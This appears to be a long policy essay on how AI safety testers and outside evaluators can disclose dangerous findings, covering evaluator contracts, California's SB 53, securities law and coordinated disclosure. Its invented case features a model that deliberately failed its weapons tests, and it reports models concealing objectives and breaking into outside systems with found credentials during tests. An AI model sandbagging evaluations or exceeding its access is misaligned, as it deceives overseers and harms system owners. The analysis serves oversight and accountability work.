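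Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more for capability findings. The model in the invented case would fall under such a ban until its release. The full findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so executives could not keep a bad result from that committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, not a public authority.

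Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. But OpenAI has to learn what an employee said before it can attest to it, and if only two or three people knew the fact, it may easily guess who spoke.

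### A report without most of its key evidence

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held roughly fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

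Redactions had mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. A company's computing budget and rate of progress are useful to competitors, so Anthropic had a good case for calling them trade secrets.

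METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The redactions left readers with less evidence to judge the disagreement.

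On 27 November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full acceleration report. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence.

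Byrne's distinction is sensible, and the FDA already treats drug companies' trial data in much the same way. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians is less able than a specialist agency to keep technical secrets. If so, it could offer the report to the UK's AI Security Institute, which it already works with.

### Evaluation as a way round employee secrecy

Evaluators working under contract have made public several things that an employee could not safely have told a journalist. METR described the agents' message board in August. On 22 October, three weeks after the dismissals, it publicly reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The three people dismissed had written in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the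 work, but the November terms give some support to the fear of narrower access.

Critics doubt that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can be a real check on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, and METR's later reports show that it can publish unwelcome conclusions. But Anthropic can still withdraw METR's authority. Unlike a bank, which cannot ask its examiners to leave, a developer can let an evaluator's contract expire. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, although it says it screens only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

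Money can create a similar dependence. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). METR and Transluce avoid this financial dependence by taking no payment for their assessments, but they still need the developer's cooperation to do the next one.

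Developers have a legitimate reason to set some limits on evaluators, because each one that holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk justifies controls on where evaluators store data and what technical detail they publish, but it does not justify letting the developer alone decide which questions they may investigate.

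Congress could give evaluators rights that a developer cannot withdraw, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed assessors. Even then, evaluators would need employees to tell them where to look, since a company can hold millions of test transcripts. The three former OpenAI employees say the company's communications about their dismissal have made colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, assessors at OpenAI may learn less than their contracts allow.

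## Who may be told what at the end of 2026: one finding worked through

Suppose the tester in the invented case works in California for a large frontier developer that is still a private company. Because the tester's job is to assess catastrophic risk, the tester is a "covered employee" under SB 53, California's AI law. The model is due for release in a week. In version A, the developer has announced the model and made no claim about biological risk. In version B, it has already said in a published report that the risk is low. The tester wants to hand over both results, with the prompts and transcripts behind them, and asks every recipient except the press to keep them confidential.

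The table shows how trade secret law, the NDA and the laws against retaliation apply to each disclosure. It is not legal advice. Courts have decided few of these questions, and a small change in the facts could change an answer.

| Recipient | Trade secret law | NDA | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Permits it | Permits it | A: SB 53, if the danger counts as catastrophic. B: also section 1102.5 |
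| Attorney | A: immune if the tester is investigating a suspected violation. B: immune | Probably cannot stop it | No statute clearly applies |
| State Attorney General | A: uncertain. B: immune | Cannot stop it | A: SB 53, if the danger counts as catastrophic. B: also section 1102.5 |
| Federal agency | A: uncertain. B: immune | Cannot stop it | Same as for the Attorney General |
| SEC | A: uncertain. B: immune | Cannot stop it | A: SB 53, if the danger counts as catastrophic. B: also section 1102.5 and Dodd-Frank |
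| Member of Congress | A: uncertain. B: probably immune | A: uncertain. B: probably cannot stop it | A: uncertain. B: probably section 1102.5, if a committee is investigating |
| Outside evaluator | Permits only what the developer has authorised | Permits only what the developer has authorised | No statute clearly applies |
| Press | No immunity, though the bare conclusion may not be a secret | Forbids it | None |

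### Why the answers change between versions

The tester is safer in version B because the misleading report probably violates SB 53. A tester who reports that violation can also rely on California's general whistleblower statute (section 1102.5) and the federal trade secret immunity for confidential reports to officials and attorneys.

In version A, SB 53 can protect the tester's job but does not expressly block a trade secret lawsuit. The tester can reduce that risk by giving the Attorney General only the conclusion at first. The Attorney General can then subpoena the evidence from the developer, so the tester never has to copy a file. This is slower, and with only a week to act, the office would have to take a warning seriously without supporting evidence.

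The tester's protection in version A also depends on the kind of harm. While SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI pointed out that it would not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the final list of harms has the same gap. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. SB 53 would have protected that warning only if the employee had reason to expect catastrophic harm.

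Version A may still involve a violation that the tester has overlooked. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promises stronger safeguards for a model that helps novices make weapons, releasing this model without them would break the law. The deception result may also be a critical safety incident that the developer must report.

A pending lawsuit could add another violation. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems without human control. If a court agreed that releasing a poorly controlled model is an unfair practice,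 an employee who reported such a release would be reporting a violation of a statute. Until then, the tester in version A can ask a lawyer about this argument but can't rely on it much.

An attorney is the safest first person to tell. The conversation is privileged, so the developer will probably never learn of it. Telling a manager creates a useful record but also alerts the developer. SB 53's anonymous internal channel is an alternative, though colleagues may guess who used it.

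Congress is harder to classify than an agency. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", and nobody has settled whether that includes a senator. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, so answering a committee's request would put the tester in a stronger position than sending an unsolicited email. The immunity requires a confidential disclosure, and the tester cannot control what a member of Congress does with the information.

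The developer's false report in version B makes a disclosure to the press easier to defend morally, but it adds no statutory protection. A court might be more reluctant to enforce the NDA against someone who exposed a lie.

If the developer in version A still says nothing on the day of release, it will probably violate SB 53's duty to publish. The tester would then have most of the protection available in version B, but the public would already have the model.

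### Contractors and employees outside the risk team

SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees, so a freelance specialist who made the same finding would have much less protection. In version B, the federal immunity would still cover a confidential report to an official, because it applies to any individual. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 would still stop the developer from using an NDA to block a report of securities fraud. But the developer could end the contract. The specialist's best response might be to claim employee status, since California generally presumes that workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, with exceptions for some professions. A contractor on a staffing firm's payroll may have rights against that firm but not against the developer.

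An engineer who comes across the results while repairing a server is an employee but probably not a covered one. In version B, the engineer can use section 1102.5, the immunity and the securities laws. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, so the engineer has even more reason than the tester to report only the conclusion and leave the prompts where they are.

In version A, no California statute clearly protects the engineer, even for telling a manager. The engineer could pass the information to a colleague on the risk team, who could then take it to the Attorney General with SB 53's protection. But the engineer could still lose their job for looking at the files.

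### When a hidden finding misleads investors

A hidden test result makes a statement to investors misleading when the statement is specific enough to rely on and the result contradicts it. The tester's first result would contradict a statement that the developer's tests found the model gives no serious help with biological weapons, but no test result would prove false a general statement that the developer takes safety seriously.

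The result must also be material. A finding that could delay the release of a company's main product probably is, whereas a weakness that engineers can fix in an afternoon may not be. Under Rule 10b-5, the company must have known that its statement was misleading or been reckless about whether it was. In version B, a dated email from the tester to a manager would be strong evidence that the company knew. The SEC can bring some cases over the sale of shares by proving only negligence.

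Private developers can mislead investors too, in funding rounds and tender offers. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a page by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, notes that the SEC's whistleblower programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, a notice of a share sale exempt from public registration. The page also lists underlying safety concerns among the possible violations, but a danger is not in itself a securities violation.

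The tester may not know what executives told investors in a private meeting. In version A, the developer could have said nothing in public and reassured its investors in a slide presentation. The SEC can demand the slides, but Dodd-Frank protects the tester only if they have a reasonable belief in a possible violation, and a guess about slides they haven't seen may not be enough.

A public share offering makes silence riskier for the developer. The company must file a registration statement describing the material risks of the investment. Investors who buy the shares can sue if the statement contained a material error or left out a required fact, and they don't have to prove that the company knew. The statement must be accurate when it takes effect, so the company must consider even a test that its staff completed in the final week, and it can amend its first draft if needed.

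In version A, a developer preparing to go public might have to tell investors about results it could otherwise keep from them. A general warning about dangerous models might not satisfy this duty, because US courts have sometimes rejected warnings of that kind. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had discovered a flaw exposing users' private data but continued to describe such problems as a risk. The court reasoned that warning investors something could happen can mislead them if it has already happened.

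Once the registration takes effect, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies and would protect the tester in version B for raising the misleading statement internally, without first contacting the SEC. Employees of two more frontier developers gained this protection in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June and that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026)).

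### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Some of these warnings describe things that had already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also admitted that people had got past its safeguards. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company disclosed that four models had entered real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests.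 One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

Anthropic also warned in the filing that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

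Critics still found the filing too mild or too narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it tells the public little about the risks to everyone else, though securities law largely requires companies to disclose only the risks that matter to investors.

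These broad warnings would make it harder for an Anthropic employee to argue that a hidden weapons result misled investors, because the company had already told them that its models have such abilities. It would be easier to make that argument about the deception result in the invented case. Investors who had been told only that models may conceal their behaviour would not know that one particular model deliberately failed its weapons tests, or that the company relied on those scores when it called the risk low.

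Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. An employee could argue that hiding a serious danger violates this duty. That argument would be a weak basis for a report, because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in how they balance these interests.

The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). A tip about a misleading safety claim would therefore reach an agency that is at least looking for such claims. *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026) reports that new private securities class actions rose 30% in the first half of the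 year, with AI cases dominating.

### The danger of telling only a few people

An employee who privately warns a friend, an investor or a business contact may violate insider trading law. While a finding is material and not yet public, the employee cannot legally sell shares. The employee can also be liable for passing the information to someone who trades on it, if the employee breached a duty of confidence for a personal benefit. Courts treat giving information to a relative or friend who trades on it as a personal benefit.

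The leading Supreme Court decision on tipping, *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), involved a whistleblower. Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance company Equity Funding, told the financial analyst Raymond Dirks about a massive fraud at the company and urged him to expose it. Dirks investigated and took the story to the *Wall Street Journal*, which did not publish it at the time. He also told clients, who sold more than $16 million of the company's securities before the public knew. The SEC censured Dirks, but the Supreme Court ruled for him because Secrist had wanted to expose the fraud and had received no personal benefit.

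The decision would help a tester who warned an evaluator or journalist for the public's sake, but not one who warned a friend with a large shareholding. It does not affect the NDA or trade secret law. A confidential report to the SEC avoids the insider trading problem, since SEC staff may not trade on what they learn.

The SEC's Regulation FD also restricts listed developers. A company that gives material information to selected investors or analysts must generally give it to the public too. It may share the information with people who agree to keep it confidential, so it can still show a finding to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator's staff must not trade on the finding if it could move the share price.

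### Two encryption warnings in one week

The best argument against going public is that someone could learn from a published finding how to cause the harm it describes, a concern that has nothing to do with company profits.

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed a case of this kind in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

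The government had referred to the findings three days earlier, in two notices that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

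A vague warning can therefore cause problems. But the companies cleared up much of the confusion without explaining the attack, by telling people which encryption was still safe and how urgently they needed to switch. An employee who gives a bare warning should try to answer similar questions. In the invented case, people would need to know that the weapons result came from a version without safeguards, and that the public version might behave differently.

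The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) a day earlier, after the government's notices. She calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time to prepare, but argues against slowing the research itself. She doubts that mathematical discoveries can stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

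Goldwasser's reasoning supports delayed disclosure better than permanent secrecy. If rivals are likely to find the same weakness, secrecy gives defenders only limited time. She also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent review, and outside researchers cannot review an attack they have not seen.

Developers do publish attacks when they think the risk is low. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use. It is sensible to treat low-risk attacks differently, although the company that made the discovery also decided how dangerous it was.

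### What software researchers do about dangerous details

People who find software flaws have dealt with this problem for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Since 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The announcement leaves out technical details that would help someone exploit the flaw.

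The deadline gives the maker a reason to act. The tester in the invented case has told the developer about the danger but has no legal right to publish if the developer does nothing. The joint statement on cryptography set no date for releasing the methods either, so outsiders must trust the two companies and the government to decide when secrecy is no longer needed.

Telling a government in secret is also risky, because some agencies exploit weaknesses as well as fix them. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for use in its own operations, then lost control of the tool that exploited it. In 2017 criminals used that tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals and companies around the world. An agency that receives AI findings should therefore have good security and a duty to help defenders.

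Coordinated disclosure also assumes that someone can fix the flaw. A company can improve a model's safeguards or postpone its release, but instructions for a biological weapon would still be dangerous after 90 days. So the prompts and transcripts behind the weapons result may need to stay secret indefinitely.

### Warning people without showing them how

A developer can usually separate the conclusion of a dangerous capability test from the method. OpenAI did this in September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would initially limit the most powerful abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Customers and officials learned of the danger without receiving a working attack. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares at the time.

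The separation works less well in two situations. If a dangerous model is already available and its safeguards are weak, criminals can learn from a public warning which model to try. In mathematics, knowing that an attack exists can encourage others to look for it. Before release, neither problem is serious in the invented case, because outsiders cannot use the model and already know that developers test whether models can help with biological weapons.

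The deception result is safer to publish than the weapons result. Knowing that a model deliberately failed its tests does not help anyone build a weapon, and other developers could use the warning to check their own tests. The developer could reasonably withhold the exact test questions, since future models might learn to recognise them, but it has no comparable security reason to hide that the scores are unreliable.

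It is harder to persuade people to believe a warning without evidence. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. A researcher could even prove such an attack works without sharing the code, by forging a signature on a message someone else has chosen. A result about biological weapons has no equally simple test. Specialists would have to read the transcripts and judge how much the model had helped, and they might disagree.

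Those specialists could work for a government agency or an outside evaluator and publish only their verdict. The security argument is therefore a good reason to keep the prompts from newspapers, but a poor one to keep them from a qualified official who can store them safely. Under American whistleblower statutes, a tester who gives a reporter one carefully worded sentence has no more protection against dismissal than one who hands over every prompt.
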